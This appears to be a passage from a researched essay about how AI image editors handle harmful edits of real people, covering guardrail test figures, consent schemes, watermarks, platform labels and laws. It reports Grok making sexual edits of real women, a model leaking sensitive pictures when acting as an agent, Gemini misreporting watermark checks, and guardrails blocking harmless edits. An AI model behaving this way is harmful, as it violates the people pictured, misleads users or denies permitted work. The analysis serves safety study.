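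Records from private editors could show which side is closer to the truth. Independent auditors would need random samples of requests from several providers, including requests that the editors refused. They would use one definition to count how often users asked to sexualise an identifiable person other than themselves, and how often the editor complied. If the critics are right, users will ask for such pictures about equally often on all the editors, and the editors will differ mainly in how many they make. Such requests will be much rarer where the provider has not advertised sexual content and its owner has not joined in, if the defenders are right.

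Users also learn what an editor will refuse and may take those requests elsewhere, so a low rate of them at a strict provider would prove little. Records from the first weeks after a launch, before the editor had a reputation, would be more informative. Comparing requests to Grok's private app with those to its public account would also help, by showing how much of the appeal came from having an audience.

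Researchers may struggle to get X to share any of this data voluntarily. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025 under the Digital Services Act, and X refused. Ofcom can compel X to answer its questions, but according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, it decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case.

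## Whether an editor can recognise a harmful edit

A provider that wants to block harmful edits first has to recognise them. Its software usually has only a picture and a written request from which to judge whether the person shown would object and whether anybody will later mistake the result for a genuine record. Tests of existing guardrails suggest that software can recognise sexual content fairly well, but they provide much less evidence about whether it can recognise deception or a lack of consent.

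### Three checks on one request

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) describes the guardrails on ChatGPT's image generator and editor. Suppose the user uploads the photograph of the colleague at the protest and asks to see the colleague in swimwear.

A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. If the request passes, a second model, trained to interpret both text and pictures, checks the photograph and the instruction together. This matters because a protest photograph is harmless by itself, and so is a request for swimwear if the picture shows a shop mannequin. If the request passes again, the image model makes the picture, and the second model checks the result before the user gets it. This last check can catch problems that the earlier ones cannot, such as an edit that exposes more of the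 colleague's body than the user asked for.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Images 2.0, reports how many forbidden pictures the checks would catch. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce such pictures, and an AI grader found violations in 685 results. The check on requests would have caught 77.2 percent of the 685, and the check on images 87.3 percent. Together they would have caught 96.1 percent, missing 27 pictures. If the two checks failed independently, they would have missed only about 20, so a picture that gets past one check is somewhat more likely than average to get past the other.

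Images 2.0 also had a "thinking" mode, which reasons about a request before making a picture. In this mode, 6.7 percent of images were violations, compared with 22.0 percent in the ordinary mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures. But the checks caught only 87.5 percent of the thinking mode's violations, and both modes gave a safe result about 99 percent of the time. A provider that switched to an image model that complied with more forbidden requests would therefore need better checks to keep the same final figure.

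### What the 1.09 percent covers

OpenAI again used prompts designed to break its rules when it tested Images 2.5. One of the two new models, Sunburst, showed the user an unsafe picture for 1.09 percent of them. The rate was 1.41 percent for the other new model, Flare, and 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, but these differences were not statistically significant. Sunburst answered 77.0 percent of the prompts with a safe picture. About one in 21 of the remaining prompts resulted in an unsafe picture that the guardrails did not block.

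On sexual content, Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 0.52 percent of the prompts, and the guardrails blocked 89.1 percent of them. The published percentages are consistent with one failure in 193 prompts. If the set was that small, the true failure rate could be nearly 3 percent.

The 1.09 percent comes from prompts of a kind few users write, so it is not the share of ChatGPT's pictures that are harmful. OpenAI defines "unsafe" by its own policies and relies on automated labels, which it says may contain errors. Nobody asked the people pictured whether they objected. The card gives no separate figure for edits to photographs of real people. Sunburst's failure rate was 1.64 percent in a category that combines "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" with religious satire, attempts to get around the safeguards and image-based requests.

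The card also gives no over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the guardrails block. This omission matters because a system that refused every request would produce no unsafe pictures.

### How much the picture counts

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, a paper by outside researchers published in November 2026, measured both kinds of error. Its benchmark, EditSafetyBench, contains 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, in 11 categories such as violence, sexual content and politics. The researchers paired each picture with the same nine instructions, for a total of 5,940 pairs. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the editor to hide or soften something sensitive, and three asked it to make the picture more harmful. Because every picture had the same instructions, any difference in how an editor treated safe and unsafe pictures had to come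 from the pictures.

| System tested | Harmful instructions blocked | Neutral edits to unsafe pictures blocked | Benign edits blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 87.1% | 24.2% | 14.0% |
| OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini | 81.6% | 22.4% | 11.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen editor, online service | 7.2% | 12.0% | 4.7% |
| Alibaba's Qwen editor, run locally | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Gemini and GPT editors responded mainly to the words of the instruction. Gemini blocked harmful instructions at almost the same rate whether the picture was safe (86.9 percent) or unsafe (87.3 percent). The researchers acknowledge that a system need not refuse to brighten a violent picture, since the picture already exists and the edit may not make it worse. But the low figures in the middle column suggest that the uploaded picture had limited effect on the guardrails.

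Sexual pictures were the main exception. GPT allowed 60.4 percent of edits to the safe ones and only 14.8 percent of edits to the unsafe ones. The researchers credit this to the long development of software that detects nudity. The models treated political pictures less consistently. GPT allowed 70.4 percent of edits to the unsafe ones and Gemini 34.8 percent, although OpenAI's policies explicitly covered political content and Google's did not.

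Some of the wrongly blocked edits would have helped the person depicted. Gemini and GPT each blocked about a fifth of requests to hide or soften something in an unsafe picture, so a user trying to blur a victim's face before sharing the picture could be refused. These requests also raise the over-refusal figures in the table. On safe pictures alone, Gemini blocked 10.9 percent of benign edits and GPT blocked 7.0 percent.

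These results may not apply to the newest editors. ChatGPT Images 2.5 uses a different model from GPT Image 1 Mini, and OpenAI's September card lists an analysis of the picture and prompt together, which its April card did not list.

EditSafetyBench also uses general instructions that openly ask for harm. Adding tears to a photograph of a protester is harder to recognise as harmful, because neither the photograph nor the word "tears" is objectionable. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested combinations like this, in which a harmless-looking picture and instruction together produce something harmful. The harm rate for these combinations in image editing was 29.0 percent for GPT-5 and 51.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Much of the harm in such cases is visible only in the finished picture, which is a good reason to check the output.

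### Thirty abusive requests in a thousand

Even a fairly accurate filter can block more innocent users than guilty ones if abuse is rare. Let $p$ be the share of requests that are abusive, $r$ the share of abusive requests that the filter blocks (its recall), and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks. The share of blocked requests that really are abusive is then

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

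Suppose 30 of every 1,000 requests are abusive, which is close to the 3 percent of Grok's image conversations that ended in a confirmed sexual edit of a real person. The table applies three pairs of error rates from EditSafetyBench to those 1,000 requests.

| Recall | Over-refusal | Abusive requests stopped, of 30 | Harmless requests blocked, of 970 | Share of blocked requests that are abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
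| 87.1% | 3.6% | 26 | 35 | 43% |
| 81.6% | 11.5% | 24 or 25 | about 112 | 18% |
| 68.5% | 0.7% | 20 or 21 | 7 | 75% |

The first row uses Gemini's figures and the other two use GPT's, so the table does not compare three settings of one filter. The pictures also differ. Gemini's 3.6 percent comes from an extra test on 200 ordinary photographs, as do both of GPT's figures in the last row. The 11.5 percent comes from the main benchmark, where even the safe pictures have risky themes. GPT's wrongly blocked requests fall from about 112 to 7 when the pictures change, so a provider cannot predict how often it will wrongly block requests without knowing what its users upload.

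The first filter blocks 35 harmless edits to stop 26 abusive ones. That is worthwhile if a sexual picture of a colleague is even twice as bad as a blocked harmless edit, and most people would think it far worse. The innocent user can also reword the request or try another program, while the colleague has no such remedy. The second filter blocks between four and five harmless edits for each abusive one. This still seems acceptable for sexual edits, but it would be a poor way to police the removal of bystanders.

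When abuse is rarer, a filter wrongly blocks more requests for each abusive one it stops. If only 3 requests in 1,000 were abusive, the first filter would stop two or three of them and wrongly block 36 others. The recall figure in this example is also optimistic, because EditSafetyBench measured it on explicitly harmful instructions.

### What the picture and the sentence leave out

Better software would reduce these errors, but it could not detect facts missing from its input. Two users might upload the same photograph of the colleague and type the same instructions, one with the colleague laughing beside them and the other in secret. Software that receives only the photograph and the instructions has no basis for treating the two requests differently.

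Deceptive use is even harder to detect because it may not have happened yet when the edit is made. Someone might edit a picture for the living-room wall and later use it as evidence. OpenAI conceded in the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers its video generator, that some deceptive content is "highly contextual and not easily detectable by classifiers". It relied partly on provenance marks for those cases.

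AI models can often judge such cases well once they have the facts. For *MPCI-Bench*, Wang and Zhang (2026) had an AI model write two situations for each of 1,026 pictures, one in which sharing the picture would be appropriate and one in which it would not. For example, it might be appropriate to send a picture of an injury to a doctor but not to an employer. GPT-5 judged 97.3 percent of the cases correctly when a short description stated who was sending the picture to whom and on what terms.

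That figure probably overstates the model's ability, since situations written for a test are clearer than real ones, and the test concerned sharing pictures, not editing them. Models also did not always act on their judgements. GPT-4o, an older model, judged 88.5 percent of cases correctly in a version of the test where an AI agent was carrying out a task. When it had to complete the task itself, it leaked sensitive visual information in 90.4 percent of the cases where sharing was inappropriate. A provider therefore has to test both whether its editor understands the facts and what it does with them.

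Social networks have more context than image editors but still find it hard to establish consent. The Oversight Board reviews decisions by Instagram's owner, Meta, about what may stay on its sites. Its *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerns an Instagram video of a woman adjusting her dress, with her underwear briefly visible. A user complained that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend without her consent. The woman, who had already closed her account, had not reported the video herself. Meta left it up, saying that without a report from her it had no indication that she was a real person.

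Meta looks outside the picture for signs that the person shown did not consent, such as a vengeful caption, a media report or a complaint from that person. It does not generally accept complaints from friends, because it cannot verify them and false ones could lead it to remove pictures that consenting adults had chosen to share. The Oversight Board ordered the video removed and held that AI-generated sexual impersonation should count as non-consensual by default.

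An editor that adopted this presumption would not have to detect consent. It would have to judge whether the result is sexual, which software does fairly well, and whether it shows a real person, which is harder but often possible. This would disadvantage people who want such edits of themselves, as Minnesota's law would. A similar presumption would not work for deception, because most realistic edits mislead nobody about anything that matters to them.

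### Asking the user to promise

The simplest way to get the missing facts is to ask the user. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of any real person without that person's explicit consent, but described no way to check for consent. Taken literally, the rule forbade brightening a picture of a friend without asking first, so few people can have obeyed it.

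OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, have a narrower rule, which prohibits using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". They separately prohibit harassment and non-consensual intimate content. A photorealistic picture of the colleague weeping would break the likeness rule, but an obvious cartoon would not. This rule is closer to what people object to, but applying it requires a guardrail to determine whether the person consented and how viewers will take the picture.

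Under the rules in OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), Sora's users eventually had to attest that everyone in a photograph had consented before they could turn it into a video.

A declaration lowers the share of abusive requests only if abusers are less willing to make it than other users. If all 1,000 users in the earlier example have to tick a box and all of them do, 30 of the 1,000 requests are still abusive. If ten of the 30 abusers decide not to tick it and everyone else does, 20 of the remaining 990 requests are abusive, so the share falls from 3 percent to about 2 percent. The box may also make a careless user stop and ask the colleague. It also gives the provider a clear reason to close the account of a user who lied, but only after the colleague has found the picture and complained.

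### Permission from the person shown

When OpenAI launched Sora 2 in September 2025, it blocked videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameos, later renamed characters. People who opted in supplied their appearance and voice, decided who could use them and could withdraw permission at any time. They could also see, delete or report any video that featured them, including other users' drafts. A stricter setting limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations.

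This arrangement reversed OpenAI's opt-out list for public figures, because doing nothing now counted as refusal. It also partly addressed the problem of blanket consent, because people could review what others made and change their minds. The other guardrails still applied when someone had given permission. In OpenAI's tests on nudity and sexual content, the checks caught 98.4 percent of unsafe videos that used somebody's likeness and wrongly blocked 2.4 percent of harmless ones. They did slightly worse on videos without a likeness, catching 96.0 percent and wrongly blocking 3.8 percent. These figures measure how well the checks found forbidden content, whether or not the person had agreed to it.

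The Sora app closed on April 26, 2026, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave September 24 as the end date for developers' access. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* describes a narrower feature that lets adults record their face and voice to make AI videos of themselves. They can later delete the recording, but videos they have already published remain. In July, users could use only their own avatars, although Android Authority's *Gemini could make avatars even better by letting you share them* (2026) reported hints in the app that they might later be able to share them with friends.

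Permissions, like the opt-out list, are harder to apply to uploaded photographs. A wedding photograph may show forty guests who have never heard of the editor. The couple could hardly edit their own pictures if the provider blocked every edit that affected an unregistered face, but registering would achieve little if it allowed all such edits. A sensible compromise would be to require recorded permission only for edits that most people would refuse, such as sexual ones. A live selfie check could also help people who want to edit pictures of themselves, by confirming that the user is the person in the uploaded photograph.

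People who believe that someone used Google's AI tools to alter their likeness without consent can upload the picture and take a selfie to prove who they are. If Google upholds the complaint, it may restrict the responsible user's account. The process is open only to adults with a personal Google account in regions where the selfie check is available, and it does not remove the picture from other websites. The complaint gives Google evidence about consent from the person best placed to provide it, but only after that person has found the edited picture.

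### Stricter rules for children

Consent is irrelevant to sexual edits of children, so the guardrail has to judge only the picture's content and the person's age. Sora 2 applied tighter limits to everything made from an uploaded picture if software detected a possible minor in it. By March 2026, OpenAI was applying stricter rules to pictures of "young-looking persons" as well as children. Some 22-year-olds will therefore have had harmless requests blocked because they looked 16, which seems a reasonable trade-off. These limits depended on who was in the picture, so they could protect children like the schoolgirls in Almendralejo.

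OpenAI also reports uploads of child sexual abuse material, and requests for it, to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and bans the accounts involved.

Ridicule is harder to recognise. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit shaming minors for their bodies or appearance, but an edit that gives a boy enormous ears could be a joke he shares with his father or part of repeated ridicule by his classmates. The boy's age alone does not distinguish the two, so the guardrail again requires information about who is asking and what they intend.

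### Protecting a photograph before sharing it

None of these measures helps if the user runs an editor without guardrails. The local version of Qwen's editor carried out every request in EditSafetyBench, including the harmful ones. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) therefore try to protect the photograph itself by adding a faint signal to it before its owner shares it. The signal is meant to make later edits fail, whatever the instruction.

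They tested the method on 300 editing tasks, some harmless and some defamatory or violent, using pictures of invented people. With FLUX.2, an open editor, the share of edits that succeeded fell from 81 percent to 3.33 percent. With a second editor, FIBO-Edit, it fell from 58 percent to 10 percent, although the signal had to be stronger and altered the picture more. Human raters also found the method prevented most edits.

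The protection is less reliable once a picture circulates. Even with a reinforced version of the method, FLUX.2 edits succeeded 55 percent as often as on unprotected pictures after processing that imitated a social network's handling of uploads. Grebe and colleagues also note that the signal cannot stop an editor from creating a harmful scene from the instruction alone.

The main limitation for the depicted person is that somebody has to add the signal before sharing the file. The colleague could protect a portrait before posting it, but not a photograph the user took at the protest. The signal also does not distinguish welcome edits from unwelcome ones, so a friend who wanted to restore a protected portrait would fail too. It works best for people who want nobody to edit a particular picture and who control how it is first shared.

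### Testing against real consent records

No published test of these guardrails compares their decisions with what the people in the pictures had agreed to. Researchers could run one by asking volunteers to lend photographs and record which edits they would accept, and from whom. One volunteer might let a sister, but not a manager, add a silly hat. The researchers would then submit each request twice, with the same photograph and wording, once from a person with permission and once from a person without it.

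An editor that received only the picture and the sentence could not do better than chance on these pairs. If it blocks a given request with probability $q$, it is right about the unwanted version with probability $q$ and about the wanted version with probability $1-q$, so its average accuracy is

$$\frac{q + (1-q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The researchers could then add information one piece at a time. In one round, users would declare that they had consent, and the researchers would tell some of them to lie. In another, the guardrail could look up the volunteer's recorded permission. Comparing the rounds would show how many unwanted edits each measure stops and how many wanted ones it blocks. For sexual edits, the researchers could run only the checks on the request and the uploaded picture, without generating any images.

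They would also need a sample of ordinary requests, because real requests do not come in matched pairs. People probably agree to have their photographs brightened far more often than to be shown in swimwear, and a guardrail could use that pattern to guess whether someone consents without knowing anything about them. If such guesses matched the consent records almost as often as a permissions system did, providers would have little reason to build that system. Frequent errors on edits that people mind about would be a reason to ask them first.

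Testing for deception would take longer. Participants would edit their own photographs, and months later the researchers would find out where the pictures had gone and what viewers had believed. They could then check whether anything in the original requests predicted which pictures would mislead people. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so outsiders would need the company's agreement before running these tests on ChatGPT.

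## Whether labels protect the audience

A provider that cannot predict which edits will mislead people could make them anyway and label the images as edited. The user would get the edited image, and viewers would know not to treat it as an unaltered record. Labeling can replace refusal only if viewers see the label and draw the right conclusion from it.

Providers disclose edits through provenance labels, which attach information to a picture about its origin and any changes to it. Some labels are signed records in the image file. Others are watermarks, which are invisible signals in the pixels that software can read.

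### How Content Credentials record an edit

The main standard for signed records is Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, OpenAI and Sony, maintains it. If the user photographs the colleague at the protest with a camera that supports the standard, the camera writes statements about the picture, including details of the camera and a thumbnail. It also computes a hash, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the picture. The camera lists all this in a "claim", signs the claim with a secret key, and stores the result in the image file. Leica released the first camera to do this in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photographs since 2025.

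If the user then opens the file in an AI editor that supports the standard, the editor keeps the camera's record and adds its own. The new record identifies the original as the "parent" of the edited picture, lists the changes, and includes a new hash and the provider's signature. In an example from C2PA, a newspaper crops a photograph and darkens its edges, and the new record lists both steps. According to C2PA (2025), the record can also include the prompt given to an AI system, so the record for the edited protest photograph could include the user's request for tears.

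To check a picture, software recomputes its hash and compares it with the signed one. The hashes will not match if somebody changed the picture without adding a record. The software then verifies the signature and checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on C2PA's trust list.

A valid result shows who signed the statements and that nobody has tampered with them since, but C2PA stresses that it does not show the statements are true. In September 2025, Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got one of the cameras to sign a picture it had not taken. Genuine pictures can also fail the check. IPTC's *Sample Content from Verified News Publishers* lists a news picture from the Canadian broadcaster CBC whose older certificate no longer validates.

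The history may be incomplete too. Someone can edit a picture in software that adds no record, and a later program can start a new record, so viewers have to rely on the latest signer. C2PA encourages toolmakers to let people control what the record includes. This protects a photographer who needs to hide a location, but it could also let a user leave out a revealing prompt.

### How SynthID hides and reads a watermark

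Google's watermark, SynthID, is part of the picture itself, so it does not depend on a record in the file. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks. After an AI model finishes a picture, the first network makes tiny changes across its pixels. The second later judges whether a picture contains the mark.

Developers train the two networks together. In simplified notation, the goal is

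$$\min_{m,\,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,\,t}\Big[\ell\big(g(t(m(v))),\,+1\big) + \ell\big(g(t(v)),\,-1\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad d\big(v,\,m(v)\big) \le \epsilon$$

Here $v$ is a picture, $m(v)$ is the same picture with the mark added, and $t$ is an everyday change, such as cropping or compression, that the developers choose at random. The detector $g$ should output $+1$ for a marked picture and $-1$ for an unmarked one, and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong output. The visible difference $d$ between the two versions must not exceed a small limit $\epsilon$. Raising the limit would make the mark easier to detect but also easier to see.

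Gowal and colleagues tested the version of the watermark that Google offers to partners on 10,000 images, using 30 kinds of ordinary change. They set the detector to wrongly flag 0.1 percent of unmarked images, averaged over the harshest versions of those changes. It found the mark in 99.98 percent of marked images after changes of random strength, and in 98.06 percent after the harshest combinations. These figures do not cover deliberate attempts to remove the mark, and the researchers consider perfect security against such attempts impossible.

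As with guardrails, false alarms matter more when the target is rare. If 10,000 of a million pictures carried the mark, a detector with these error rates would find nearly all of them but also flag about 990 unmarked pictures, which would be 9 percent of all the pictures it flagged. Google could reduce false alarms with a stricter setting, but the detector would then miss more marks.

The watermark in this version holds 136 bits, or about 17 letters of plain text, which is enough for an identifier but far too little for an edit history.

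### Where each mark disappears

A signed record stays with a file only if the software that handles the file keeps it. The Decoder found that videos from OpenAI's Sora kept their Content Credentials when a user clicked the download button but lost them when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". A screenshot produces a new file without the record.

A watermark often survives a screenshot. In July 2026, fact-checkers at Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, as eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) reported. But heavy compression or filtering can weaken the watermark. EBU Spotlight also found that the SynthID detector missed a Google-made picture after someone photographed it on a screen.

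Since May 2026, ChatGPT's pictures have carried both Content Credentials, which are a signed record, and a SynthID watermark, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's website to check for either. OpenAI explains that the signed record holds more detail while the watermark lasts better. If a social network strips the record, the watermark can still show that the picture came from OpenAI's tools, but viewers can no longer see what the user changed.

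Neither mark shows whether an edit matters. If the user removed the bystander from the protest photograph, it would carry the same mark whether they wanted a living-room print or false evidence of who attended. MSPoweruser's *Google Photos' SynthID AI labels on AI content* reports that SynthID may not register a very small edit, such as changing the colour of a flower in the background. Adding a baton to a distant police officer's hand may alter no more of the picture than that.

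### Three checks on the White House photograph

People could tell without a watermark that the White House had altered its picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, because the unaltered version was already online. Reporters at The Intercept asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, to check the altered picture for Google's SynthID watermark, to find out whether someone had used Google's AI to add tears to her face. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) reports that Gemini gave three different answers on the same day.

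In the first check, the reporters uploaded the White House's picture, a cropped copy of it and the unaltered photograph. Gemini replied that Google's AI had probably made or modified the first two and that the last appeared to be the original. A few hours later, Google said it could not reproduce this result, so the reporters tried again. This time Gemini called the White House's picture an authentic photograph, described Levy Armstrong as stoic and did not mention SynthID. In the final check, less than an hour later, Gemini said that SynthID had found no sign of Google's AI, but that it could not rule out the use of another company's AI.

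The Intercept had already published the first answer and had to amend the article and its headline, according to a note on its *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026). Google never explained the discrepancy, so outsiders could not tell whether the first check was a false positive or the last one had failed to detect a mark.

These results do not show that the detector is unreliable, because the reporters received its findings through a chatbot, which could have misreported them. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, documented such a fault in July. When a user uploaded several files in one chat, Gemini repeated its verdict on the first file for all the others, even if one was a real photograph and the next was an AI-generated video. Google fixed the fault that month. It does not obviously explain the January results, since Gemini's first reply to The Intercept distinguished between files in the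 same chat.

Readers would have learned little even from a consistent answer. A positive result would have shown that somebody had used Google's AI on the picture, but not that the tears were false. A negative result would not have ruled out the use of another company's editor. The original photograph was much more useful because readers could compare it with the edited version and see exactly what had changed. A provider could offer the same comparison by including a thumbnail of the original in the signed record, if the user and the person depicted did not mind viewers seeing it.

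### Whether platforms show the labels

Most viewers will never upload a picture to a detector, so they depend on social networks to read the marks and display a label. In October 2025, reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to click to see. The test used one clip, but the companies had been promising such labels for more than a year.

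Larger tests found higher labelling rates, but many files still went unlabelled. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that autumn, and the platforms labelled 169 (33 percent). When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 files, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 and was the only platform that had not improved.

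Much of the failure came from companies using the standards in different ways. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's AI wrote its disclosure in an older kind of metadata that LinkedIn did not read. Pinterest read OpenAI's Content Credentials but not Google's, which used a different version of the specification. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every one of OpenAI's files, so reliable labelling is possible when the AI company's system matches the platform's.

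Indicator's figures come from AI-generated pictures and videos, and labels may work less well for edited photographs. YouTube, for example, now makes a label permanent if Content Credentials indicate that a video is fully AI-generated, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. A real recording with false tears added is not fully AI-generated, so the uploader could still change its label unless somebody edited it with YouTube's own tools.

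Viewers also have trouble checking pictures for themselves. Gemini recognised only Google's marks when Schenk tested it, so anyone suspicious of a ChatGPT picture had to know to use OpenAI's checker. In August 2026, Indicator looked for public detectors from 13 large providers and found none for seven of them. Of the other six, only one provider's detector recognised every test picture from its own AI.

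### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated and AI-manipulated pictures in a form that software can read. The duty began on August 2, 2026, but systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the European Commission. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice on meeting this duty agree to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

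The Act separately requires "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use an AI system, to disclose deepfakes, a category that includes a realistic picture edited to show a calm protester in tears. People who use an editor for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers. A company's press office would therefore have to label such a picture, but a private user who posted one of a colleague would not. Viewers of the private user's picture depend on the provider's hidden mark and on a platform that displays it.

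California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on August 2. As amended on September 30, it requires providers to put a hidden disclosure in pictures that their systems create or alter (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026). The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the picture. It does not have to show what the system altered. The amendment dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label.

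Californians will therefore see the information only if somebody displays it. Large platforms will have to detect provenance data, show it to users and stop removing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). TechInformed reports that this duty starts on January 1, 2027, and that the rules for cameras and other recording devices start on January 1, 2028.

Since September 1, 2025, measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies have required providers to add both a visible label and hidden metadata to AI-generated pictures that could confuse the public. Platforms must check the metadata and tell viewers when content is, or appears to be, AI-generated. A provider may leave out the visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the picture, but it must keep a record of the request for at least six months. A couple could therefore get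 an unmarked wedding print, and investigators could check the record if a user lied.

### The burden on trivial edits

The usual objection to universal labels is that they don't distinguish removing a speck of dust from inventing an event. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta was labeling real photographs "Made with AI" when they had only retouched them, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The new label is less insulting but also less informative. If phones come to use AI on almost every photograph, viewers will learn nothing from a label that appears on all of them.

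Legislators have partly answered this by exempting small changes. California's law does not require a disclosure for "minor modification", which includes sharpening, resizing, cropping, and changing brightness, contrast or colour. The EU exempts standard editing assistance and edits that do not substantially alter the picture or its meaning. Both laws would require a mark if the editor added tears to the protest photograph, but not if it only corrected the exposure.

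California's list is easier to apply, but it would let somebody darken a doorway until the man in it vanished, as would the newsroom distinction between tone and content. The EU's test would cover that edit, but the provider would have to judge what the picture means. Under either law, the provider would also have to check the finished picture, because a request for more brightness can change other things.

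A provider can keep a signed history of every content change without putting a warning on every picture. Readers who doubt a picture can open its history, and platforms can reserve prominent labels for realistic changes to people and events. Somebody would still have to choose which pictures get a prominent label, but a mistake in that choice would harm the user less than refusing the edit.

### What labels do to belief

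In *Labeling AI-Generated Content*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2024) distinguish labels that explain how content was made from labels that warn it may mislead. "Edited with AI" explains how an image was made, but viewers may read it as a warning. A label's wording affects how people read it. For *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked people in five countries about possible labels. Participants associated "AI generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" more with misleading content.

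Labelling content as AI-generated can be an effective way to tell people that it is fake, according to research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage cited by The Washington Post. The effect of labels on belief in true content is a harder problem.

In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested AI labels on headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". If labels on pictures have the same effect, a label on a harmlessly edited photograph of a real protest would make some viewers doubt that the protest happened.

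Missing labels can also mislead. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 1,568 people true and false headlines and asked which they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false ones. When some of the false headlines carried warnings, people would consider sharing 16.1 percent of the labeled ones and 36.2 percent of the unlabeled ones. Apparently some people took the lack of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the story.

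These figures suggest how much coverage labels need. If a share $s$ of false items carries a warning, the average sharing rate is

$$16.1\,s + 36.2\,(1-s)$$

This equals the original 29.8 percent when $s$ is about 0.32, so warnings on fewer than a third of false items would do more harm than good. Indicator's first audit found labels on 33 percent of AI posts, which is close to this threshold. At the 67 percent that LinkedIn and Pinterest reached in March, the sharing rate would fall to about 23 percent. The calculation is only illustrative, because it applies results from false-news warnings on headlines to AI labels on pictures and assumes that people trust unlabelled items equally however common the labels are. Still, it is a reason to worry about patchy labelling as well as a complete lack of labels.

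Forgers can exploit this trust by choosing an editor that adds no marks, so that their pictures look clean while those of honest people using mainstream editors carry labels. Gowal and colleagues also discuss attackers who copy a watermark onto a picture that should not have one. An attacker could do this to make a genuine photograph of police violence look AI-made. One defence is for the provider to keep a compact description of each picture it generates and trust a watermark only if the picture matches a stored description. Storing the descriptions costs money, and false matches increase as the collection grows.

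### A trial of labels against refusals

To test whether labelling an edit can replace refusing to make it, researchers could show people a realistic feed of news pictures. Actors would pose for the photographs and agree to every edit. Some pictures would be untouched, some would have harmless edits, such as removing a litter bin, and some would have edits that change the story, such as adding tears.

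Participants would see one of five versions of the feed. In the first, no picture would have a label. In the second, every edited picture would have the label "Edited with AI". In the third, only one in three edited pictures would have that label, to imitate patchy enforcement. In the fourth, the label would name the change and let people open the original. In the fifth, the untouched photograph would replace each misleading edit, as if the editor had refused to make it.

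The researchers would wait a week before asking participants what had happened at each event and whether particular photographs were genuine, because people may remember the tears but forget the label. With about 1,600 people in each group, the study would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 45 percent in the share of participants who held one false belief.

If people who saw the detailed labels had about as few false beliefs as those who saw the untouched photographs, and trusted genuine pictures as much, providers would have little reason to refuse edits for the audience's sake. If viewers still had many false beliefs despite the labels, or the labels made them doubt genuine pictures, refusing edits would still protect them in a way that labeling did not. Results from the third feed would show whether platforms should wait to introduce labels until they can apply them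 consistently.

### Pictures that deceive nobody

No result of this trial would settle what an editor owes the person depicted. Grok's edits on X harmed the women in the pictures even though anyone who saw the edits could also read the requests that produced them, which disclosed the editing about as clearly as any label could.

A hidden mark could help such a person if somebody reposts the picture. The mark may identify the company whose editor made it, and the company may be able to trace the account responsible, though other people will already have seen the picture by then.

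## What edited pictures do to viewers, and who can detect them

A hidden mark helps only if the editor adds one and somebody reads it. Viewers of an unlabeled edited picture have to rely on their own eyes, detection software or other evidence about the event. Experiments suggest that when these fail, the picture can distort what viewers remember and believe.

### False memories from edited pictures

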